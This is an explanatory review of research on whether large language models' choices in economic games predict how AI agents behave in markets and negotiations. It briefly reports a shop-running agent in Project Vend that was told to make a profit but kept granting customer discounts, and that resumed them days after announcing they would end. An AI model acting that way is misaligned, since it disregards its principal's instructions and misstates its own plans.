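# Whether human-like behaviour in economic games predicts how AI agents act in markets and negotiations

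## The games, the agents and the inference from one to the other

An economic game is a laboratory task with fixed rules and payoffs, in which researchers use a player's choices to measure a trait such as fairness, trust or risk aversion. Economists and psychologists have run these games with people for decades. Recently, researchers have given the same games to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have often found that the models choose much as people do. Companies also use language models as AI agents, which do things such as make offers or place orders on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. Whether a model's choices in the laboratory predict how it acts in a market matters to the principal, whose money is at stake, and to the counterparty, the person or agent on the other side of the deal.

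*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports how two versions of ChatGPT played six games. Where the chatbots departed from typical human play, they were mostly more generous and cooperative. The paper suggests that this might suit such systems to negotiation, dispute resolution and caregiving. It also estimates an objective from the games, meant for predicting the models' behaviour in new settings. Both proposals extend the results to situations well outside the games.

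### The six games

The theoretical benchmark for each game is the choice of a player who cares only about their own payoff and expects everyone else to do the same. Researchers interpret departures from that benchmark as signs of a trait. The rules below are from the versions that Mei and colleagues used.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who cannot reward or punish the choice. A selfish player would give nothing, so researchers use the amount given as a measure of altruism.

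In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers as little as possible. Researchers treat the size of the offer as a measure of fairness and the rejection of a low offer as spite, since rejecting it costs both players money.

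In the trust game, an investor decides how much of a sum to pass to a banker. The experimenter triples that amount, and the banker decides how much to send back. A selfish banker keeps everything, so an investor who foresees this passes nothing. The amount the investor passes measures trust, and the amount the banker sends back measures fairness, altruism and reciprocity.

In the public goods game, each of four players decides how much money to put into a common pot, and every player then receives half of the pot's total. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and two dollars to the group as a whole, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although all four would do better if everyone contributed everything. Contributions measure cooperation and altruism, and holding back while others contribute is called free-riding.

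In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives the highest combined payoff, but each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Researchers use the game to study cooperation, reciprocity and strategic reasoning. Mei and colleagues ran it for five rounds. Selfish players defect in the fifth because the other player cannot punish them in a later round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

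In the bomb risk game, a single player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open, one of which holds a randomly placed bomb. The player earns a reward for each box opened but loses everything if the bomb is among them. A player who opens *k* boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − *k*)/100, so the expected reward is *k*(100 − *k*)/100 times the reward for one box. This multiple peaks at 25 when *k* is 50. A risk-neutral player therefore opens 50 boxes, and a player who opens fewer is risk-averse.

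The benchmark for a selfish player depends on what that player believes about others. In the records of human play that Mei and colleagues used, fewer than a fifth of responders in the ultimatum game would accept an offer as low as $1. A proposer who knows this has a purely selfish reason to offer much more. An even split in the ultimatum game is therefore weak evidence of fairness. It is much stronger evidence in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse.

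### A game session and a deployment

Mei and colleagues ran the dictator game on a language model by sending it one short message. They told the model that it was paired with another player, that it would divide $100 and that the other player would simply receive whatever it gave. They asked for a single answer, with the amount to give away in square brackets. The only standing instruction was the default one, which told the model it was a helpful assistant. Software extracted the number from each reply and the researchers checked it by hand. They normally ran each role 30 times, in separate sessions.

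Nobody received any money. The "other player" was a phrase in the prompt, and the researchers calculated payoffs afterwards by pairing the model's answers with recorded human choices.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how different a deployment can look from an economic game. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a marketplace for its staff. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee's answers became the standing instructions for their agent. The agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on the company's messaging platform, and they closed deals without asking their owners for approval. In the version of the market whose deals were honoured, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and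 the employees later met to hand over the goods. Anthropic notes that earlier research on bargaining between AI agents had tended to use hypothetical items.

Some deployments also last far longer than a game. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, reported in June 2025, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small office shop for about a month. It could search the web, request restocking, change prices at the checkout and chat with customers. It also needed a tool for keeping notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. A bad decision in the first week could still be costing money in the fourth, which can't happen in a game that ends once the model gives a single number.

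Length, tools and free conversation make a deployment harder to predict, and acting for a principal also changes what generosity means. In the dictator prompt, the $100 nominally belongs to the model, and giving half of it away costs nobody anything. In Project Deal, the model still received no money, but every dollar an agent overpaid reduced the gift card its principal collected at the end. A model may therefore weigh its principal's payoff against a stranger's gain differently from how it weighs its "own payoff" in the game.

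*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI adviser as an economic agent that behaves as though it had preferences, which may differ from the user's. In the model, the adviser's payoff can depend on the conversation and on the state of the world, but not on how the user's decision turns out, because the adviser never sees the outcome. The user can also veto every action with real consequences. The employees in Project Deal had given up that veto, so any preferences their agents had affected the trades directly.

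### The chain of inference

Getting from human-like play to confidence in a deployed agent takes five claims:

1. The model's choices in economic games resemble people's choices.
2. Those choices reveal an objective, such as a particular weighting of the model's own payoff against the other player's.
3. The objective is stable. It does not change with framing (the wording, order or setting of a task whose payoffs stay the same) or from one session to the next.
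4. The objective survives a principal's instructions.
5. The objective governs what the agent does in markets and negotiations.

A model may play economic games as people do without weighing payoffs as they do. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a 2025 workshop, raises the possibility that an advanced model's training data include much of the behavioural literature, so that it has learned both the classic tests and the answers researchers expect. An even split in the dictator game might then reflect recall more than generosity, and that recall would be of little help in negotiating the price of a second-hand bicycle. Prediction also doesn't require resemblance. A model that maximised its own payoff in every game would behave like few people but would be very easy to predict.

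From a model's choices, researchers infer an as-if objective, the goal that best predicts those choices, without claiming that the model represents it internally. This step is difficult too, because several goals can fit the same choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that cooperation may reflect concern for the other player, reciprocity as a means to one's own gain, or a mistaken belief about the opponent. Apparent selfishness may likewise come from failing to plan ahead.

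All three sources of cooperation can produce the same opening move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the last round, a player who cares about the other keeps cooperating, while one who cooperated only for the sake of later rounds stops. A single sale to a stranger resembles that last round, so an agent's cooperative opening moves are not enough to predict how it will treat the stranger.

Stability is a harder problem with AI models than with human subjects. *AI Behavioral Science* stresses that researchers can identify an as-if objective only for the contexts and prompts they have sampled. A provider can also update a model between tests without announcing it, and one model may have several behavioural profiles that different cues bring out. An estimate from a single prompt might describe one profile accurately and miss the one that appears when the model works as a purchasing agent.

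Instructions further complicate the inference from games to agents. Immorlica and colleagues distinguish an AI system's inherent preferences from those that a user's prompt induces, and they note that the inherent ones can affect how far the system follows the prompt. An order to bargain hard might therefore replace the objective measured in the games, change it, or barely affect it. We can't determine which from a test in which the system isn't acting on anyone's behalf.

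That leaves transfer, the use of preferences measured in one task to predict choices in another. Abels and colleagues found that preferences measured in elicitation tasks, short choice tasks built to isolate a single preference, did not consistently predict how language models played three games about shared resources and collective risks. However, behavioural models that they fitted to one of these games kept some predictive value in the other two. These results suggest that the choice of test matters a good deal, even among laboratory tasks.

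Research on people has long faced this problem. Motives inferred in one setting may predict little about behaviour in another, although measures of risk preference have some predictive power. *AI Behavioral Science* treats whether objectives inferred from an AI system's behaviour carry over to other settings as an empirical question, and allows that such as-if objectives could be more or less stable in AI than in humans. Even if an agent's objective stayed the same, it would not be enough to determine the outcome of a negotiation, because skill also matters. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that the more capable of two Claude models got better prices for the same items.

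### Three meanings of reliance

People who ask whether they can rely on an AI agent may mean different things. A market operator mainly needs to predict what the agent will do, a counterparty needs to trust it to treat them decently, and the principal, who pays for the agent, needs to trust it to serve them loyally.

The same finding can be good for one party and bad for another. Suppose a model kept splitting gains evenly even after its principal had told it to get the best price. The model would be predictable and its counterparties would benefit, but the principal would have a poor negotiator. The principal is better off if instructions override the objective the model showed in the games, provided the new objective is the principal's own.

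Anthropic tries to make decency and loyal service compatible. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as those on whose behalf Claude acts and whose instructions carry weight. Other people's interests also count, but in a negotiation this means that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. This kind of decency concerns how the agent deals with people and does not require it to give money away. The six games are poorly suited to measuring it because a player only picks a number or a move and has no opportunity to mislead anyone in conversation.

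The office shop shows that an agent's behaviour can fit some of these meanings but not others. Anthropic told the agent running the shop to make a profit. Customers talked it into numerous discounts, and it gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the discounts, the agent announced a plan to end them but was offering them again within days. It was kind to its customers, and anyone who had watched it for a while could have guessed that it would probably grant the next discount request, but it lost money for the business.

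In its December 2025 report on the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic suspected that training its models to be helpful had led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Kindness is probably not the whole explanation. In the first phase the agent had quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them, so some of its apparent generosity may have been ignorance of what the goods cost. For the second phase Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, made purchase costs permanently visible to the agent, had it check prices before quoting them and moved to newer models. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, and with so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell from the shop's accounts how much of the earlier loss came from niceness and how much from not knowing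 what goods cost.

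## The behavioural Turing test and its results for newer models

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the claim that chatbots and people behave alike in economic games. It is the journal version of the study whose six games appear above. Its abstract describes ChatGPT-4 as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" in its game choices and its answers to a personality questionnaire. The study tested March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it calls ChatGPT-3 and ChatGPT-4, and OpenAI has since released several generations of successors. The study still matters because later researchers have reused its games, human data and test.

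### What the chatbots did

The human data came from MobLab Classroom, a platform for running economics experiments in class. The 88,595 players, most of them college or high school students, played the games between 2015 and 2023. Mei and colleagues gave the chatbots the same instructions and usually ran 30 sessions per role, but ran 80 for the bomb risk game and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma.

In the dictator game, ChatGPT-4 gave away exactly half of the $100 in every session, while ChatGPT-3 gave $35 on average and people gave $26. ChatGPT-4 also offered exactly half every time as the proposer in the ultimatum game. Mei and colleagues matched the chatbots' choices with recorded human ones and found that about 92% of human responders would have accepted an even split. ChatGPT-4 therefore earned about $46 per game as proposer, while human proposers averaged less than $34. In the dictator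 game, where the recipient could not refuse, the even split cost ChatGPT-4 $50.

As the responder in the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4 most often said it would accept as little as $1, as a selfish player would. Its other common answer was to demand $50.

In the trust game, ChatGPT-4 usually invested about half of its money, whereas people tended towards one extreme or the other. When it played the banker and received $150 from a $50 investment, it sent back about $89 on average, compared with about $59 for people and $112.50 for ChatGPT-3. Both chatbots also contributed more than the average person in the public goods game. Many people kept everything as dictator, as banker or in the public goods game, but neither chatbot ever did.

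Both chatbots mostly made the risk-neutral choice in the bomb risk game, which is to open 50 boxes. Human choices varied much more, and a distinct group of people opened only one box.

In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT-4 cooperated 91.7% of the time, ChatGPT-3 76.7% and people 45.1%. If ChatGPT-4 cooperated in the first round and the other player defected, it always defected in the second. Both chatbots often went back to cooperating later, even if the other player kept defecting. Because it cooperated so often in the first round, ChatGPT-4 would have earned about $205 in that round against the recorded human players, more than half of whom defected, while a person in the same position would have earned $345.

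On the personality questionnaire, ChatGPT-4 scored higher on agreeableness than only 32% of the people who took it, and ChatGPT-3 scored higher than only 17%. Mei and colleagues treat agreeableness and the tendency to cooperate as distinct traits, but anyone using the questionnaire to predict how the chatbots would play would probably have expected them to be less generous than they were.

### How an AI passes the test

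In Alan Turing's original proposal, an interrogator converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mei and colleagues replaced the interrogator with a calculation. For each role, they drew one action at random from the chatbot's answers and one from the human records, then checked how common each action was among people. The more common action counted as more human, and equally common actions tied. They repeated the draw 10,000 times.

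The prisoner's dilemma has only two actions, so it is easy to work out the result by hand. In the first round, 54.88% of people defected and 45.12% cooperated, which makes defection the more human action. ChatGPT-4 defected 8.33% of the time. There are three possible outcomes:

- ChatGPT-4 defects and the person cooperates, so the AI's action counts as more human. The probability is 0.0833 × 0.4512, or 3.8%.
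- Both choose the same action and tie. The probability is 0.9167 × 0.4512 + 0.0833 × 0.5488, or 45.9%.
- ChatGPT-4 cooperates and the person defects, so the AI's action counts as less human. The probability is 0.9167 × 0.5488, or 50.3%.

Two randomly chosen people would tie about half the time and otherwise win equally often. ChatGPT-4 lost about 13 times as often as it won, because it was too cooperative. It did much better in most of the other roles.

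| Role | ChatGPT-4 more human | Tie | ChatGPT-4 less human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% |
| Trust game, investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| Trust game, banker | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Public goods game | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Bomb risk game | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% |
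| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |

ChatGPT-4 never lost as the ultimatum proposer because it always made the most common human offer. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of people who choose action *x*, and let *m* be the most common action. No action has a larger share than *m*, so a player who always chooses *m* can't lose. If no other action is equally common, that player ties with probability *p*(*m*) and wins the rest of the time. A one-line program that always defects would therefore win 45.1% of its comparisons in the prisoner's dilemma and tie the other 54.9%.

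The test measures how typical an action is. An AI that reproduced the human distribution exactly would win and lose equally often, as two people do when compared with each other (39.5% each on average, with ties making up the rest). ChatGPT-4 won more often than it lost, so its choices were more typical than those of a random person. Calling this result "indistinguishable" from human play is misleading. Mei and colleagues point out in a footnote that an interrogator who knew how the AI plays would identify it more often, and that a player who always made the most common choice would then lose.

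The average also doesn't show how badly ChatGPT-4 did in its two worst roles, the investor in the trust game and the player in the prisoner's dilemma. Both involve relying on a stranger who could take advantage. Dealing with a stranger in a market is more like those roles than like opening boxes, where ChatGPT-4 did very well.

### One subject and many

The chatbots' choices clustered more tightly than human choices did, but the two spreads measure different things. Most of the human records contain one choice per person, so their spread shows how much people differ from one another. A chatbot's 30 answers all come from one subject. A person who believes in equal shares might also split the $100 evenly 30 times, and Mei and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's variation may be similar to that of one individual.

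Giving ChatGPT-4 the same prompt another thousand times would only produce a more precise estimate of how it answers that prompt. The test also doesn't check whether any single person plays all the games as ChatGPT-4 does. It compares choices one role at a time, so a model could make a typical choice in every game and still combine them in a way that no human does.

Mei and colleagues are optimistic about the results. They suggest that ChatGPT-4's consistency makes it more predictable, though they worry about a loss of diversity when one system deals with huge numbers of people. They also suggest that generosity suits chatbots to negotiation and caregiving, but the argument is weaker for negotiation. The banker who returns $89 instead of $59 is a good partner for the investor, but someone who had hired that banker to act for them would be $30 worse off.

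Mei and colleagues caution that their results may not extend far. The human players were mostly students, the study used a small selection of games, and it tested chatbots at one point in a fast-changing technology. They recommend tailoring such tests to the tasks people give AI systems, and ask readers to treat the findings as an illustration of a method. They also found that rewording a game could change the chatbots' choices.

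### The test on four later models

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 100 valid answers from each model in five roles and compared them with the same human data. A model passed a role if its action was at least as typical as the human action in more than half of the comparisons. GPT-4o passed all five roles, DeepSeek and Qwen each failed one, and Llama failed two.

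The five roles were the dictator, the proposer and responder in the ultimatum game, and the player in the public goods game and in the bomb risk game. They excluded the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, which included the two roles in which ChatGPT-4 had done worst. By the same pass mark, ChatGPT-4 would have failed as the investor in the trust game, with 34.8%, and narrowly failed the prisoner's dilemma, with 49.7%. GPT-4o's passing in all five roles is therefore little evidence of whether newer models had become more human-like in the two omitted games.

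The replication also confirms that a model can pass without varying its choices as much as people do. Wang, Yao and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each model's choices as a fraction of the available range, averaged over the five roles. The figure was 0.231 for people, 0.218 for Llama, which failed the most roles, and only 0.054 for GPT-4o, which passed them all. Llama may have failed despite its human-like spread because its choices were spread over different values from people's.

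The models also differed from one another. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave more than people did in the dictator game. In the public goods game, DeepSeek contributed more than people did but Qwen contributed less, so Qwen's giving in the dictator game would have been a poor predictor of its contributions. In the bomb risk game, GPT-4o and Llama were more cautious than people, whereas DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50 boxes.

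### Ultimatum offers by stake and opponent

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, studied the ultimatum game in much more detail. They varied the sum from $10 to $10,000, whether the model was told the other side was a person or another AI, and whether it played for itself or advised a human. They ran each of six models 50 times on every combination. They accessed GPT-5 mini through its developer's service and ran the other five, all open models, on an ordinary laptop, so the results describe cheaper models.

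People usually offer 40% to 50% in this game. The models' average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the study. Mistral 7B also offered more than half on average, which is hard to explain as fairness. Gemma 3 (23.2%), a DeepSeek model (33.1%) and Llama 3.3 70B (44.1%) were in between.

The percentage that most models offered depended on the size of the sum, which in theory shouldn't affect it. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered the offer by about 13 percentage points for the small Llama, 9 for the large one and 5 for both DeepSeek and Mistral. Gemma's offers rose by about 6 points, and GPT-5 mini's did not change significantly. A test at $100, the sum that Mei and colleagues used, would therefore incorrectly predict how most of these models divide $10,000.

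The opponent mattered at least as much. After allowing for the size of the sum and the model's role, Araujo and Uhlig found that DeepSeek offered 27 points more to a person than to an AI. The small Llama offered people 13 points more, and GPT-5 mini and Mistral about 7. Gemma offered people 24 points less. The large Llama made no clear distinction between people and AIs, but was far more sensitive to its own role. It gave away about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering only about 20% when it advised a person. For most models, someone who knew the sum and both players could predict the offer well, although the rule was different for each model.

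The models also had to explain their offers. Many described rejection as the main danger and a large offer as the safe way to get something. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 of $10 and offer the other $9 to an AI. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite has made some of them too generous, but they did not test this. They also warn that a model's explanation may not describe what produced its offer. If the explanations are accurate, some of the apparent altruism comes from a bad estimate of what the other side would accept.

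By contrast, low offers can do well against an AI but badly against a person. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much of the best available payoff each proposer gave up, assuming that a person would refuse any offer below 25%. When GPT-5 mini played for itself, it was the closest of the six to the selfish benchmark. It gave up about 8% against an AI but would have given up about 60% against a person, because many of its offers were too low.

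### Predicting the other player

A good proposer needs to anticipate what the other side will do, which is separate from wanting to be fair. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, studied this ability in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from 411 people who each played 300 rounds against one of 15 bots, each of which followed a pattern that an attentive player could exploit. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and an open model, GPT OSS 120B, play 20 games of the same length against every bot.

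The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people. Their advantage came largely from spotting the bots' patterns sooner, since people eventually reached similar win rates. More complicated bots were harder for all the players to beat, and none could beat the most complicated non-adaptive bot. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

To find out how the players differed, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes and repeatedly revises short programs. They looked for simple programs that could predict a player's next move from the game so far. The program that best fit the human data counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the Gemini models used a table of which move the opponent tended to play after each previous move, and the program for GPT-5.1 used a larger table. The human program predicted the models'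 choices less well than the programs fitted to them did, and the models' programs were also worse at predicting people.

These programs are hypotheses about how the players chose, and the human program describes average play, which may not fit a skilled player. The bots were also far more regular than most human opponents. Still, people and models showed similar overall trends in their win rates while apparently following different rules. A close match on a summary figure, such as a win rate or an average offer, may therefore be a poor guide to the next choice. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues warn that models with this ability could outmanoeuvre people in negotiations. That concern is reasonable, but rock-paper-scissors involves no bargaining, so these results don't establish it.

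Newer models can also predict how people play without playing that way themselves. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team includes all four researchers who ran the original behavioural Turing test, and it drew on the same MobLab records. In most of the game tasks, however, the model had to predict or imitate human players. It played for itself in only one game, a number-guessing contest. General-purpose models were relatively good at predicting the average human choice but underestimated how much people differ. An agent could use such predictions to make a fair offer or to find the lowest offer a person will accept, and we can't tell which it will do from how well it predicts.

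### Reasoning and cooperation

ChatGPT-4 answered without first working through the problem at length. Many later systems are reasoning models, trained to produce intermediate steps before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same developers. Each model played each game 100 times. The table lists the non-reasoning result first, then the reasoning result.

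| Models compared | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contribution to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

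The reasoning model gave less and cooperated less in every comparison, although the drop was small for Claude outside the dictator game, and DeepSeek-V3 already rarely cooperated. Whether reasoning made the models less human-like depends on the game. People in the MobLab data gave about 26% in the dictator game, so most of the reasoning models came closer to the human average by giving less. In the prisoner's dilemma, o1 and the Gemini reasoning model went from cooperating far more than people to cooperating far less. These comparisons with people are rough because Li and Shirado used their own wording and payoffs.

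Two models from the same developer may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tried adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o alone. It contributed to the public good 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when it had to reason in 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one trial with five steps, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The instructions described the rules and asked for a choice but didn't tell the model to earn as many points as possible, so that goal seems to have come from GPT-4o's own reasoning. An agent in a market normally receives a goal from its principal, so the effect may not be the same size there.

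Selfish play reduced group earnings when the game was repeated. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but groups earned less overall the more o1 players they contained. A principal might therefore want o1 as its agent, whereas a market operator would prefer that all the agents be GPT-4o.

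### Models released in 2026

Reasoning doesn't make all recent models selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. Differences between developers explained more of the variation than model size, generation or reasoning ability did.

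Affonso compares these figures with a human average of about 37%, but that average comes from single-round games. The models played ten rounds against other models and fixed strategies, never against people. This evidence therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5.4 is slightly more cooperative than a person.

The last round is more informative, because a player who cooperates there has nothing further to gain. People cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time at first and in 56.9% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. In a test that stopped after a few rounds, the two models would have seemed to have similar intentions. Affonso notes that the Claude models may simply tend not to reason backwards from the end of the game, so their behaviour does not prove concern for the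 other player.

Later versions of a model can behave very differently from earlier ones. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The OpenAI comparison mixes age with size, because Nano models are smaller than Mini models. The larger GPT-5.4 was nearly as cooperative as GPT-4o Mini. Even so, a company that tests a model and then upgrades to its successor cannot assume that the result still holds.

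Cooperation also predicted bargaining poorly. In games where two models each claimed a share of a sum, the models' average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, and those that cooperated most in the prisoner's dilemma did not demand less.

Results for a single model can vary as widely as results for different models. In Li and Shirado's one-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96 times out of 100. In Affonso's repeated game, it cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round, even though repeated play gives a selfish player more reason to cooperate. Li and Shirado described the cooperative option as giving 100 points to a partner, which makes the generous choice obvious, while Affonso called the options J and F and listed the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) similarly presents the dilemma as a choice between investing in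 a green project and a blue one, so that players are less likely to pick an option because it looks cooperative. But the two studies of Gemini 2.0 Flash also used different payoffs and opponents, so their results don't show how much of the gap came from the wording.

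## Estimating a model's objective and checking it against changes of wording

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. If someone regularly buys apples when oranges cost the same, an economist concludes that they prefer apples, even if they say otherwise. The method only works if the choices are consistent. If the shopper buys whichever fruit is nearer the door, no ranking of apples and oranges will predict the next purchase.

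To estimate a language model's as-if objective, researchers assume a formula for the objective and find the version that best predicts the model's choices. They can then check whether that version still predicts the model's choices when the wording changes but the payoffs don't.

### Fitting the own-payoff weight

Mei and colleagues assumed that a player tries to maximise a weighted average of the two players' payoffs:

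*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

The own-payoff weight, *b*, lies between 0 and 1. A player with *b* = 1 is selfish, one with *b* = 0 cares only about the partner, and one with *b* = 0.5 maximises the total.

To estimate *b*, the researchers tried a range of values and, for each one, calculated the average score of every available action against the recorded human players. They then measured how far each actual choice fell short of the best score, as a proportion of that score, and squared this shortfall to get the squared error. For example, ChatGPT-4 kept $50 as dictator when a selfish player could have kept $100, so its shortfall at *b* = 1 is 0.5 and its squared error is 0.25. The estimate is the value of *b* with the lowest average squared error across the games.

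The best value of *b* was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. The average error for people was only slightly lower at *b* = 0.6 (0.04) than at *b* = 0.5 (0.05). No single weight predicted people's more varied choices as accurately as the chatbots'.

In the ultimatum game, however, the best value of *b* was 1.0 for both the chatbots and people, which would make them all selfish. For the proposer, this happens because generous and selfish players would make similar offers when responders often reject low ones. ChatGPT-4's error was 0.01 at *b* = 0.5 and rounded to zero at every weight shown from 0.6 to 1.0, so its offers of an even split provide very little evidence about which of those weights is right.

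No weight between 0 and 1 in the formula can explain why a responder rejects an offer, since a rejection costs both players money. A weight of 1.0 comes closest because rejecting a low offer costs the responder less than it costs the proposer. Someone who demands $50 out of a sense of fairness therefore gets the same estimate as someone who would accept $1.

### Dividing $100 under two formulas

The dictator game reveals a more basic problem. If the dictator gives away *g* dollars out of $100, the weighted average is

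*b*(100 − *g*) + (1 − *b*)*g* = 100*b* + (1 − 2*b*)*g*

The player should keep everything when *b* is above 0.5, because every dollar given away lowers this score, and give everything away when *b* is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the score is 50 however the player splits the money. The linear formula is therefore compatible with ChatGPT-4 always giving away $50, but it doesn't explain that choice, because a player with *b* = 0.5 would score the same by giving $3 or $97.

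Every split is a best choice at *b* = 0.5, so the error there is zero for any player, as Mei and colleagues found for people and both chatbots. A program that picked a number at random would also have zero error. The same is true of the banker in the trust game, who divides a fixed sum. These two roles therefore pull the overall estimate towards 0.5 regardless of how the player behaves.

Mei and colleagues recognised that the linear formula ignores how a total is divided, and also tried one with square roots:

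(*b*√own payoff + (1 − *b*)√partner's payoff)²

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function. The square roots make each extra dollar count for less the more a player already has, so the best choice is usually somewhere in between the extremes. In the dictator game, the score is highest when *b*/√own payoff equals (1 − *b*)/√partner's payoff. Rearranging this gives the share that the dictator keeps:

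*b*² / (*b*² + (1 − *b*)²)

At *b* = 0.5 the dictator keeps $50, as ChatGPT-4 did. At *b* = 0.6 the dictator keeps 0.36/0.52 of the money, or about $69. Under the linear formula, a dictator with the same weight would keep all $100. An own-payoff weight is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

Mei and colleagues also estimated *b* separately for each game, using a statistical model in which players usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. The table shows some of the results.

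| Role | People, linear | ChatGPT-4, linear | People, square-root | ChatGPT-4, square-root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 0.500 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trust game, investor | 0.535 | 0.532 | 0.570 | 0.566 |
| Trust game, banker | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.475 | 0.395 |
| Public goods game | 0.526 | 0.491 | 0.518 | 0.475 |

In the dictator game, people and ChatGPT-4 look almost the same under the linear formula but clearly different under the square-root one. The weights estimated for ChatGPT-4 under the square-root formula range from 0.395 as banker to 1.000 as proposer, so no single weight would describe it accurately in both roles.

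Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a staff working paper published by the US Federal Reserve Board, used a third formula, in which players dislike unequal outcomes. If the dictator offers a share *p* of the pot, its value to the dictator is

(1 − *p*) − *α* × max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *β* × max(2*p* − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the dictator keeps. The second is a penalty for keeping more than half, and the third is a penalty for keeping less than half. When the offer is below half, raising it by one percentage point lowers the dictator's share by one point but reduces the penalty in the second term by 2*α* points. The best offer is therefore exactly half if *α* is above 0.5 and zero if it is below 0.5. Unlike the linear formula, this one explains why a player would choose exactly half.

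Cook and colleagues tested ten models whose weights are public. Most offered close to half, while Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered nothing or close to it. The paper reports its estimates of *α* as logarithms. Converted back, they are about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick and between 1.5 and 3.7 for eight other models. Gemma 3's offers didn't vary enough to produce an estimate. The human figure the paper cites, from a review of earlier experiments, is about 0.42.

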